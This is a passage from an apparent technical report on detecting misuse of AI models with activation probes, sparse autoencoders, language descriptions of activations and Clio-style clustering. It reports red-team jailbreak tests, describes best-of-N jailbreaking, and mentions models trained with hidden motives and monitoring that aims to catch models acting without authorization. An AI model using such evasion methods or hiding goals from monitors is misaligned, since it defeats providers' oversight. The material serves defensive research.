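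When the probe sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combined error was lower than that of either one alone. The error bars are wide and most overlap, so the saving in cost is better established than the gain in accuracy. The probe alone cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as the language models. One cascade beat Gemini 2.5 Flash at about 2% of its cost, so it must have sent on fewer than 8% of cases, or shorter ones than average.

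As the second check, the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged fewer ambiguous requests than Gemini 2.5 Flash but missed nearly twice as many short attacks. Cascades that used Pro did worse at every level of cost.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a more cautious cascade, in which the probe can clear an exchange but cannot block one by itself. A linear probe scores every exchange as the model generates its reply. If the score is high enough, a text classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier. The whole system flagged only 0.05% of the traffic, so more than 99% of the exchanges sent to the classifier were cleared.

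Like the first Constitutional Classifiers, the system targets weapons rather than ordinary crime, so its accuracy may not carry over to fraud or hacking, though its costs are more likely to. Anthropic compared it with three designs that did not use probes and paid people to attack all four. The last column counts attacks that drew detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions.

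| System | Running cost (first row = 100) | Live traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

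The system with the probe uses about one-fortieth of the computation that the single classifier does, but the probe accounts for only part of that reduction. Newer models, better software and the two-stage arrangement had already reduced computation to less than a fifth of the single classifier's. Adding the probe then reduced it by a further factor of eight.

The evidence that the probe also made the system more secure is weak. If the system had been as vulnerable as the cascade without a probe, attackers would have found about 1.7 serious jailbreaks on average in 198,000 attempts, and roughly half the time they would have found one or none by chance. The new system also refused slightly more live traffic than that cascade.

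The evidence that the probe and the text classifier make different mistakes is firmer. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges with human attackers, the probe's scores agreed less closely with those of a text classifier than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other, which makes the probe more useful as a second check. Combining the probe with one small classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. The researchers tuned the combination on the same data they used to test it, which makes the result look slightly better than it is, although weighting the two equally did almost as well. On its own, the probe stopped nearly as many attacks as the Haiku classifier but flagged more harmless scientific questions.

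### Labelling the harmful passage

Ordinary training on whole conversations can penalise a probe for correct scores. If a conversation begins with routine programming and ends with a request for help stealing passwords, its label is "harmful", so training penalises the probe for scoring the opening as harmless.

Cunningham and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the training penalty to give most weight to the tokens with the highest scores, so the probe is penalized little for scoring the opening as harmless. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens, which keeps a single odd token from getting a whole exchange flagged. In their tests, the two changes together worked better than either alone.

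*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes how Reflection AI trained a probe for Beam on separately labelled passages. A language model divided each conversation into distinct requests, actions and explanations. A second step applied a fixed series of questions about the company's cyber policy to each passage, taking into account everything that came before it. When an answer was uncertain, the process followed both branches and labelled the passage only if every branch led to the same verdict. This produced more than a million labelled passages from 52,387 training conversations. Some of the conversations came from real use, some from outside suppliers, and others from an automated attacker that tried to get AI agents to misbehave.

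The probe is small, with about 350,000 parameters. At one layer of Beam, it condenses each token's 5,120 activations into 64 numbers, which it uses to update a memory of 128 numbers. The score for a token therefore depends partly on earlier tokens in the conversation.

Alfano and colleagues trained otherwise identical probes on either passage labels or whole-conversation labels and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The passage-trained probes scored about 0.90 at finding harmful requests and 0.86 at finding harmful replies, while the conversation-trained probes scored about 0.64 and 0.61. Whole-conversation labels were slightly better for judging whether a conversation contained any harm (0.96 against 0.95). A provider that wants to interrupt a harmful reply therefore needs passage labels, but the cheaper whole-conversation labels may be good enough for choosing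 which accounts to review.

### A probe against text classifiers

The main test used 6,282 conversations that were new to the probe. The researchers set thresholds so that each system would flag at most about 5% of harmless conversations in a separate set. The table compares the probe with Kimi K3, an open-weight model given written instructions, which was the best of three text classifiers at finding harmful passages. The last three rows use outside data.

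| Measure | Reflection AI's probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless passages flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Conversations containing harm caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Ordinary coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |
| Single harmful requests caught | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Single harmless security requests flagged | 5.7% | 2.9% |

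Reflection AI emphasises the 20-percentage-point gap in the first row, but the probe also flagged more harmless passages, so the systems were not compared at equal false positive rates. Most of those false alerts were in conversations that contained harm elsewhere. The probe flagged 21% of the harmless passages in such conversations and only 0.8% in wholly harmless ones. Many of the flagged passages that the researchers read appeared to be harmful after all, so the labels may have been wrong. The probe also did best on the measure that compares systems across a range of low false positive rates, so its advantage in locating harm is probably real but smaller than 20 points.

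The probe also had the advantage of training on a million labels produced by the same process as the test labels, while the text classifiers had only a written policy and one attempt at each passage. Some of the gap may therefore come from this training rather than from the use of activations. Alfano and colleagues did not include a text classifier trained on the same labels, which would have settled the question. In Anthropic's tests, where the text classifiers had been trained for the task, the probe alone came close to the best of them but did not beat it.

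The probe and Kimi K3 performed almost equally well on whole conversations. But at a stricter threshold, meant to flag only 1% of harmless conversations, the probe caught 80.2% of the harmful ones, while the best text classifier, GLM-5.3 Flash, caught 73.3%. Strict thresholds matter most to a provider because harmful conversations are rare.

The text classifiers raised fewer false alarms than the probe on ordinary work. Out of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some as long as a million tokens, the probe flagged 18, or 0.56%. Kimi K3 flagged one and GLM-5.3 Flash flagged none. The conditions were not identical, because the classifiers judged each session as a whole and used their own thresholds for this test. At the probe's rate, a provider with 10 million such sessions would get about 56,000 false alerts.

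All three text classifiers also beat the probe on single requests when false positives had to stay low. The test used 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless requests from CyberSecEval, a public set of security tests made by Meta. Kimi K3 caught almost as many of the harmful requests as the probe did and flagged about half as many of the harmless ones. The probe had been trained mostly on long sessions with AI agents, which look quite different from single questions.

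The same threshold can produce very different false positive rates on different data. Reflection AI's probe flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions but 6.9% of harmless conversations in the test data from real deployments. A provider therefore has to measure the rate on its own traffic.

A probe also has to raise the alert early enough to be useful. In 2,828 conversations that contained harm, the first alert came during the first harmful passage in 1,586 cases, before it in 279, and after it in 795 (28%). The probe never raised an alert in the other 168. Late alerts can still support an investigation, but by then an agent may already have carried out the harmful step.

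Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that an automated attacker from Gray Swan, a security company, had made against Beam. Without the probe, 8.27% of attempts had succeeded, while with it, 0.56% would have succeeded without triggering an alert by the end of the reply. The attacker had never faced the probe, so the result measures how well the probe detects existing attacks.

### What continuous monitoring costs

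Judged by arithmetic operations alone, a probe seems to add almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a linear probe that reads all the layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model with 27 billion parameters. The probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

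Running a probe can also slow the system or require more hardware. The software that runs the model has to copy activations to the probe, and a provider that wants to stop harmful text before a customer sees it has to hold each token until the probe has scored it. Reflection AI measured the effect with Beam running on four graphics processors (GPUs) for 64 simultaneous users. When the probe shared one of the four GPUs, the system produced 4.8% less text per second, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When the probe had a fifth GPU to itself, the system produced only 0.6% less text per second. The study's summary reports the 0.6% figure, but the system used 25% more hardware in that setup, so output per GPU fell by about a fifth.

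Even so, Kramár and colleagues point out that running a comparable language model over every conversation could double a provider's costs. Early probes were much cheaper but only modestly accurate. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model. The later results came from better training and better ways of combining tokens, which add little to the running cost.

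*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to reuse the model's own computation, which Anthropic has used since June 2026. After Claude replies, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation's safety. The model's intermediate results for the conversation are still in memory, so the only extra computation is processing the instruction and generating a few tokens. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation, which a probe cannot do.

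On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger text classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, not the share of all misuse that either method finds, since both could miss the same cases. However, Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, which suggests that it adds to them.

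### OpenAI's activation classifiers

In November 2026, Makelov, Xu and colleagues at OpenAI described how to train the company's probes, which it calls activation classifiers, in *Training activation classifiers for safety and alignment*. In the comparison of designs by Alfano and colleagues, OpenAI's probe resembles Google's in most respects. Both use a small neural network to transform the activations and attention to combine the tokens. OpenAI adds a decay to the attention and labels each turn of a conversation, which is finer than labelling the whole conversation but coarser than labelling passages.

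Alfano and colleagues also tested a probe with a similar attention mechanism, trained on their own passage labels. It caught 88.4% of harmful passages and wrongly flagged 16.7% of harmless ones, worse than Reflection AI's probe on both measures. But it was not a copy of OpenAI's system and lacked features that might have helped.

OpenAI has said the most about how it uses activation classifiers, or probes, on its own models. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that monitors the company's internal traffic. Probes are the first layer, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. According to SecurityWeek, the classifiers inspect the model's activity at every token it produces. The system is meant to catch a model that acts without authorization, rather than a customer who commits a crime.

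### What an alert from a probe establishes

An alert from a probe means that the text produced activations similar to those of examples people had labelled as misuse. That can be good evidence of what the text means, but it is weaker evidence of a crime. Harmful examples are far more common in training data than in real traffic, so a score of 88% does not mean there is an 88% chance that the user is a criminal.

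Like a text classifier, a probe gives the same text the same score whoever sends it, so it also can't be used to determine who is asking or whether they have permission. In one of Reflection AI's own synthetic conversations, a user tells an AI agent to destroy the records on a billing server and presents this as routine work on a system that is being retired. The probe flagged both the request and the agent's compliance, while Kimi K3 flagged neither. The request is labeled harmful in the data, so the probe was right. But companies do erase servers when they retire them, and an administrator with permission might write something very similar. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need to know who owned the server and whether the owner had approved the work.

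The score also does not show what caused it. The probe might be responding to a plan to deceive someone, or only to vocabulary that was common in the harmful training examples. Testing on ambiguous requests, as Google did, can expose a probe that relies too heavily on vocabulary, but it does not explain an individual alert.

Finally, a probe works only with the model it was trained on. Another model's activations have a different meaning, so the provider has to train and test a new probe for each model. Reflection AI's probe would also need retraining if the company changed its cyber policy. Running a probe also requires access to the model's activations, which a bank using the model through an API doesn't have. The bank can run a text classifier over its employees' requests, but it would need the provider to run a probe for it.

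## Whether tools that explain a model can reveal harmful use

A probe can flag a conversation without anyone knowing what raised its score, because detection needs only a score that tends to be higher for harmful cases than for harmless ones. Explaining the score requires identifying what it responded to, in terms a person can check. An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't help catch more offenders.

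An explanation could help a provider in three ways. It could show a reviewer what triggered an alert, and so where to look in a long conversation. It could show that a detector relies on the wrong cue, such as polite wording. It could also reveal kinds of misuse that nobody has labelled, which a probe trained on labelled examples may well miss. So far, the evidence is strongest for exposing wrong cues.

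### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single activation seldom has a clear meaning, because the model uses it for many purposes. A sparse autoencoder converts a token's activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero. Engineers train it only on activations, without labels for what the text means.

If *x* is the list of activations for one token, the autoencoder first computes a value for each feature *i*:

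*f*ᵢ = max(0, *e*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ).

Here *e*ᵢ is a list of weights and *b*ᵢ is a constant. The dot stands for the same weighted sum that a linear probe computes. Any negative result becomes zero. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the activations from its *m* features:

*x̂* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ + *c*.

Each *d*ᵢ is the pattern of activations that feature *i* stands for, and *c* is a constant list. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following total as small as possible:

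*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ).

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the total for every active feature, so training favours descriptions that use only a few. A larger λ makes this penalty stronger. Engineers also limit the size of each pattern *d*ᵢ, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the features and enlarging the patterns.

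Some designs replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, used an autoencoder with about 512,000 features that kept only the 64 largest activations for each token. They trained it on more than 140 billion tokens. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) had already trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet.

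A person or another model names a feature by reading the texts in which it is most active and suggesting what they have in common. The resulting name can be misleading. The best-known feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is named after the Golden Gate Bridge. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique of the research that described this feature, estimates from a graph that the name fits less than 10% of the feature's activity, when its value is very high. The rest of the time, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge.

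### A fraud script and a fraud-awareness lesson

An invented autoencoder with two activations and three features shows how named features could help a reviewer. The two texts in the example are a script for a caller who pretends to be from a bank and asks for a passcode, and a lesson that teaches customers to recognise such calls. The weights for the three features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The patterns *d* are the same as the weights, each constant *b* is −0.2, *c* is zero and λ is 0.1.

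| | Fraud script | Fraud-awareness lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 2.0, 0.1 | 2.0, 1.5 |
| Feature 1, "asks for a passcode" | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Feature 2, "warns about fraud" | 0 | 1.3 |
| Feature 3, "describes cooking" | 0 | 0 |
| Rebuilt activations | 1.8, 0 | 1.8, 1.3 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Sparsity penalty | 0.18 | 0.31 |

Suppose a classifier doubles the first feature, subtracts three times the second and subtracts 1. The script scores 2.6, which converts to a 93% probability of harm, and the lesson scores −1.3, which converts to 21%. A reviewer can see that both texts ask for a passcode and that the warning accounts for the difference in their scores.

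An ordinary probe could also separate the two texts. With weights of 2 and −3 on the raw activations and a constant of −1.4, it would give the script 2.3 and the lesson −1.9. The autoencoder has added an explanation without improving detection, and the explanation's accuracy depends on how accurately the features are named. A caller who poses as the bank's fraud department may also warn about fraud. If the second feature responds to that warning too, the reviewer will see a reassuring label on a criminal script.

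### Conflicting results on features as detectors

Researchers hoped that classifiers built on features would be better detectors. A classifier that depends on a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn incidental patterns in its training data, and so should work better on unfamiliar requests.

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, published in October 2024 by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic, compared features with raw activations for classifying prompts about biological weapons. The researchers asked readers to treat the results as preliminary, like remarks at a lab meeting. Features matched or slightly outperformed raw activations on synthetic prompts but did slightly worse on prompts written by people. Their clearest advantage was on prompts that had been translated into other languages or encoded, where they scored 0.96 against 0.90 for raw activations,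 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Google DeepMind's results, published in March 2025, were much less favourable. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other collections, some with unfamiliar jailbreaks. They also rewrote alarming requests to make them harmless, for instance by asking only for synonyms of the key words.

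A linear probe on the model's raw activations scored 0.999 on unfamiliar requests. The best single feature from a sparse autoencoder did worse, even on the training data. Combinations of about 20 features could fit the training data but did noticeably worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Even a probe on the autoencoder's full reconstruction of the activations scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower than the raw-activation probe on unfamiliar requests, so the autoencoder had discarded some relevant information. The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority, partly because they had also given disappointing results elsewhere.

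A month later, Tillman and Mossing, who work at OpenAI, reported more favourable results with GPT-4o. Their tasks were to find harassment and violence in passages labelled by experts, spot wrong answers to factual questions, and tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Probes on features generally beat probes on raw activations when the model could do no extra computation. When extra computation was possible, it worked better to add a question, such as whether the passage contained violence, and probe the activations at the end of the question.

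The disagreement is partly due to differences between the tasks. Tillman and Mossing recorded each feature's highest value in a passage, which helps when the evidence is scattered over hundreds of tokens. Smith and colleagues gained little from this, probably because Gemma collects information about a request at the token that ends the user's turn. On film reviews, where the last token already carries most of the signal, using the highest values made the feature probe worse.

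The baseline also matters. Tillman and Mossing's raw-activation probe read only the last token, so the features' advantage may come partly from using the whole passage. Taking the highest value of each raw activation did not help, since a single activation has no stable meaning. But an attention probe can also combine evidence from many tokens, and Smith and colleagues cite work in which features did not consistently beat such probes. According to *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a summary of a wider comparison, feature probes did not consistently beat simpler methods under difficult conditions either.

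The third difference is that Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoder on extra biology texts, while Tillman and Mossing used no task-specific texts. The features of the first autoencoder carried over well to other languages, but probes trained in English on the features of the second carried over poorly. That fits the idea that an autoencoder needs training on plenty of text about the relevant crime, though the two studies differ in too many other ways to prove it. Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE probes for PII detection* argues that tests on clean, well-labelled data may underestimate how well features work. Goodfire is an interpretability company and has a commercial interest in whether they do.

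Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argues that Google DeepMind's result does not settle whether sparse autoencoders are useful. He says even a perfect autoencoder might not produce better classifiers, because a rule that uses few concepts does not necessarily generalise better than one that uses many. He would rather test what happens when people use their understanding of features to decide which ones a detector may use. His point about interpretability is fair, but it gives a provider no reason to screen traffic with features. The probes that Google, Anthropic and Reflection AI described in 2026 all use activations directly.

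### Exposing the wrong cue

In their experiments, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind found features useful before deployment. When Smith and colleagues looked for the features that best separated their harmful examples from their harmless ones, one of the best responded to question marks. Some of the harmless examples were questions, but all the harmful ones were instructions. A detector trained on that data could have learned to treat any question as harmless, so the researchers cleaned the data before running the main comparison.

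Bricken and colleagues found a similar fault. Their classifier treated instructions about academic formatting, such as a word count and italic headings, as strong evidence that a request was harmless. The feature representing these instructions was active in 10–15% of the prompts in several synthetic collections, mostly in harmless prompts. When they removed the feature and retrained the classifier, its scores fell on most of the synthetic collections but not on the prompts written by people, as one would expect if the cue came from how a model had written the synthetic examples.

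This matters for detecting crime because providers rely heavily on synthetic examples. It also means that Google DeepMind's comparison slightly understates the value of features, since the features helped to clean the data on which the linear probe then outperformed them. Other methods can find such cues too. Smith and colleagues mention a team that got similar results by reading the texts that scored highest on an ordinary probe, which takes much less computation than training an autoencoder.

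### GAVEL's readable rules

Another approach is to decide in advance which concepts a detector should use. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) defines 23 "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, building trust or discussing payment, and combines them into rules for nine kinds of misuse: phishing, attacks on databases, three types of scam, racist content, anti-LGBTQ content, election propaganda and conversations that reinforce delusions.

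For each element, the researchers collected a few hundred short texts and told the model to think about the element while revising each one. They recorded the model's activations as it wrote and trained a small neural network to recognise all 23 elements. During a conversation, the network checks the activations every few tokens. The system keeps a list of the elements found so far and raises an alert when the list satisfies a rule. A provider can change a rule without retraining anything, as long as the new rule uses only existing elements.

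The table simplifies the rules for the five crimes most relevant here. The detection rates are approximate and follow from GAVEL's published accuracy figures for the open-weight model Mistral-7B. The last column gives invented examples of lawful text that also fits each rule.

| Crime | Elements required | Detected | Related harmless chats flagged | Lawful text that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Creating content, plus telling someone to click or provide something, or personal information | 94% | 0% | A shop's newsletter with a link |
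| Database attack | Writing a database query, plus incorrect syntax | 88% | 0% | A student's faulty homework |
| Tax scam | A threat, plus taxation | 86% | 2% | A tax office's warning of a penalty |
| Romance scam | Emotional engagement, plus an instruction or a means of payment, plus building trust or posing as human | 100% | 0% | A companion chatbot that suggests a walk |
| Shopping scam | Personal information, a means of payment and an instruction | 90% | 0% | A real shop's checkout assistant |

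GAVEL scored 0.99 across all nine categories of misuse, where 1 is perfect, and its average false positive rate rounded to zero. A classifier trained on whole categories, using the same kind of activations, scored 0.97 and wrongly flagged 7% of harmless conversations, so breaking misuse into smaller concepts seems to have helped. GAVEL also worked in Spanish and Mandarin with English training texts, and it added less than 1% to the time per token.

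However, GPT-4.1 wrote the training texts and all the test conversations, both harmful and harmless. On conversations from two public collections, GAVEL wrongly flagged 8.8% of those from UltraChat and 0.8% of those from DialogueSum. At the higher rate, a provider with 10 million harmless sessions would get 880,000 false alerts. GAVEL's broad rules may be one reason for these errors.

GPT-4, given written instructions for each category, did as well as GAVEL on plainly worded violations but much worse when the researchers disguised them. GAVEL also caught 73% of conversations in which a model slipped self-promotion into medical advice, while GPT-4 caught 24%. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so a current text classifier might narrow that gap.

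GAVEL shows a reviewer which rule an alert came from and which words triggered each element, information that a score alone lacks. Anyone can read the phishing rule and notice that it also covers newsletters. But the elements are trained classifiers. The one named "threat" learned from texts the researchers chose as examples of threats, and it may have learned something else those texts had in common. Rozenfeld and colleagues measured only detection, so it remains unknown whether reviewers who see the rules make better decisions.

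### Descriptions in ordinary language

Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as what kind of text produced them. Oracle Lens, which *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses for comparison, describes activations in short phrases.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method at Anthropic that describes a model's activations without requiring a question about them. One copy of the model turns the activations for a single token into a few short paragraphs, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activations from that text alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction, so the text plays the role of features in a sparse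 autoencoder. The trained systems accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

Training does not reward a description for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions made false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. General themes were more reliable than details. For a passage about Korean historical records, a description might correctly mention the dynasty but name a source the passage never cited. Claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true.

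These tools would therefore help a reviewer of a suspected fraud most in recognizing that the conversation is about fraud, which is already the easiest thing to see. They are least reliable on the details that would matter in an investigation, such as the intended victim or a claimed employer. The reviewer can check claims about the text against the text itself, but can't check claims about what the model had inferred in the same way.

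Even a correct description may not have come from the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two earlier tools on simple facts, such as a country's currency. With the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B, the better tool answered 64% of the questions correctly, but the same model scored just as well when given only the original text. With a second model, text alone did better, at 68% against 61%. In further experiments, the describing model often answered from its own knowledge when it knew facts that the model it was describing did not.

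Anthropic's method may share this weakness. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the describing model starts as a copy of the model it describes, so it is hard to tell whether a statement comes from the activations or from the describing model's own expectations. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* compares systems that started training from plausible explanations with others that started from deliberately bad ones. It concludes that the results, if they hold at larger scale, cast doubt on the method's usefulness.

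Descriptions can also leave things out. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training can make an oracle omit particular concepts from its answers even when they are present in the activations. An answer that doesn't mention fraud therefore doesn't show that the use was innocent. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes training that reduces omissions and invented details, so some of these faults may be fixable.

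Such descriptions take too much computation to use for screening traffic. Anthropic's method generates about 500 tokens for each token it describes, so describing a 10,000-token conversation would require generating about 5 million. Describing only the 20 tokens around a probe's alert would require about 10,000, which is reasonable for a serious case.

### Looking for misuse that nobody has labelled

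Sparse autoencoders and language descriptions do not need labelled examples of misuse, so they might reveal a crime that the provider's policy writers had not imagined. A provider could, for instance, compare the features common in banned accounts with those in ordinary traffic, much as Smith and colleagues compared their two collections.

The closest evidence comes from tests of models rather than customers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which an automated auditor tried to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. With language descriptions, but without the model's training data, the auditor succeeded in 12–15% of attempts. Without the descriptions, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

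Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in that game. They were trained on general text and had features for some of the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the motive behind those habits. An autoencoder could likewise lack features for a new type of crime, because its training data would contain few examples. Anthropic's results with self-assessment suggest that a provider may find more harmful use by asking the model about each conversation than by using autoencoders.

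### What a fully transparent model could not show

All these tools are imperfect, but even if engineers could read every step of a model's computation without error, they might not be able to tell what each customer was using the model for.

Tools that explain a model would reveal only what it computed from the text it received. If a hired tester and an intruder send the same words and nothing else, the model's activations are the same, apart from tiny rounding differences. A perfect explanation would therefore be identical in both cases, and a conclusion from it that the user had permission would be wrong about the intruder.

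In terms of probability, let *T* be everything the model receives, including files and the results of its actions, and let *A* be its activations. The customer's purpose can affect *A* only by affecting *T*. Therefore

Pr(criminal purpose | *T*, *A*) = Pr(criminal purpose | *T*).

Once an ideal reader has taken full account of the text, the activations add nothing about the purpose.

Interpretability could still help, because a model may pick up a hint that a tired reviewer or a small text classifier misses, such as a job title that does not fit the questions. But there is evidence that current tools get little from activations that they could not get from the wording of the request. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested 38 detectors on 15 open-weight models, using harmful and harmless requests reworded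 in unfamiliar ways. Ordinary probes that read activations at the end of the request did about as well as text classifiers trained on the same examples. In every model, a classifier based on word counts beat the original version of Latent Guard, a monitor designed to find harm in activations.

Activations from just before the reply were more informative. Using them, the detector caught 44% of the harmful requests, while the models' own refusals caught 32% at the same false positive rate. But the gain tracked each model's decision about whether to refuse, so such a detector is least useful when a criminal has persuaded the model to help. Google DeepMind's near-perfect probe does not contradict these findings, because a good text classifier might have scored as well on the same requests.

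A model can also be wrong about its user. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that its activations represented the user as a native Russian speaker, based on misleading cues, and they traced the behaviour to faulty training data. The description helped explain the model's mistake, but it wasn't evidence of where the user came from. Likewise, if an intruder claims to be a security tester and the model accepts this, a truthful explanation will show that the model treated the user as a tester, which may be why it helped, but it won't show whether the claim is true.

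Activations can, however, reveal something absent from the conversation if it comes from the model's own training, such as a hidden objective. These tools are therefore more promising for examining a company's own model than for judging its customers.

If the provider gave the model records such as the account's history or a letter from the network's owner, the model might well distinguish the tester from the intruder. The missing information would then come from the records, not from tools that explain the model, and a person or an ordinary text classifier could use those records too.

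## Connecting requests across sessions, accounts and companies

The other requests a customer makes often reveal the purpose of a single request. Someone might ask on Monday who approves payments at a certain company, on Wednesday ask for a polite reminder about an overdue invoice, and on Friday ask how to register a web address. Each request is common in office work, but all three from one person about the same company start to look like preparation for fraud.

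A provider can see the pattern only if it connects the requests, which becomes harder as an offender spreads them over sessions, accounts and providers. Connecting them also requires the provider to keep some record of each request, but many business customers want it to keep none.

### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose 1 customer in 10,000 is a criminal, and a criminal is 1.5 times as likely as a lawful customer to send each of 20 requests. The odds that a given customer is a criminal start at 1 to 9,999, and a single request barely changes them. If the requests are independent evidence, all 20 together multiply the odds by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, which raises them to about 1 to 3. If the criminal divides the same requests evenly among ten accounts, the two on each account multiply the odds by only 2.25, to about 1 to 4,400, so no account stands out.

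Real requests are not independent. A hired security tester who sends the first five will probably send the other 15 too, so the later ones do little to distinguish the tester from an intruder.

Patterns across requests also reveal repeated attempts to get past a block. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker rewords a blocked request hundreds of times until one version gets through. If each version has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 95%. A classifier that scores each request separately will probably miss one of them, but a provider that counts each account's blocked requests will almost certainly notice the other 299.

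Connecting accounts also introduces errors. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so a matching rule that wrongly links one unrelated pair in a million produces about 500,000 false links. A shared network address is weak evidence, since everyone in an office may use the same one. Investigators need several shared details that together are unlikely to match by chance, such as the same payment card, unusual prompt template and target.

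### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic built Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to find patterns that nobody had thought to look for. The paper *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system works.

Clio first extracts attributes from each conversation. It counts some directly, such as the number of turns, and uses a model to supply others, such as the language and a short description of the task. It then converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

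A standard method, k-means, sorts the embeddings into clusters. It starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Suppose four descriptions have the one-number embeddings 1, 2, 9 and 10, and two centres start at 1 and 2. In the first round, only the 1 goes to the first centre, and the second centre moves to 7, the average of the other three. In the next round, the 2 switches to the first centre because it is closer to 1 than to 7. The centres settle at 1.5 and 9.5, with two descriptions each.

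A model then reads sample conversations from each cluster and writes a title and summary for it. Clio groups similar clusters under broader headings, so an analyst can start with a few dozen headings and work down to thousands of clusters. The analyst can also sort the clusters by size, growth or scores from safety classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, less than a twentieth of a cent per conversation.

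In its ordinary form, Clio has four layers of privacy protection. First, the model leaves private details out of the descriptions. Clio then discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. The model also leaves private details out of the cluster summaries, and a last check removes any cluster whose summary still contains them. Private details include anything that would identify a person, a small business or a village. When Anthropic audited a run on 5,000 conversations, it found no private information in the final clusters. But Clio's output is free text, so it comes with no mathematical guarantee of privacy.

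That audit does not cover the runs in which Anthropic looks for misuse. For these runs, the company drops the size thresholds and the last check, because a minimum number of accounts would hide an offender who used only one. It can also trace results back to individual accounts. Privacy then depends on access controls that let only a small number of authorised staff see the results.

### The automated accounts that Clio exposed

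In one safety run, Clio found a large cluster of conversations in which many different accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself. Staff investigated the accounts, found an automated network producing spam designed to rank highly in search results, and banned it. Clio also exposed accounts that all used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and others that resold access to Claude. Some of these groups had varied their wording enough to evade a simple text search, but Clio could still link their conversations because it compares meanings.

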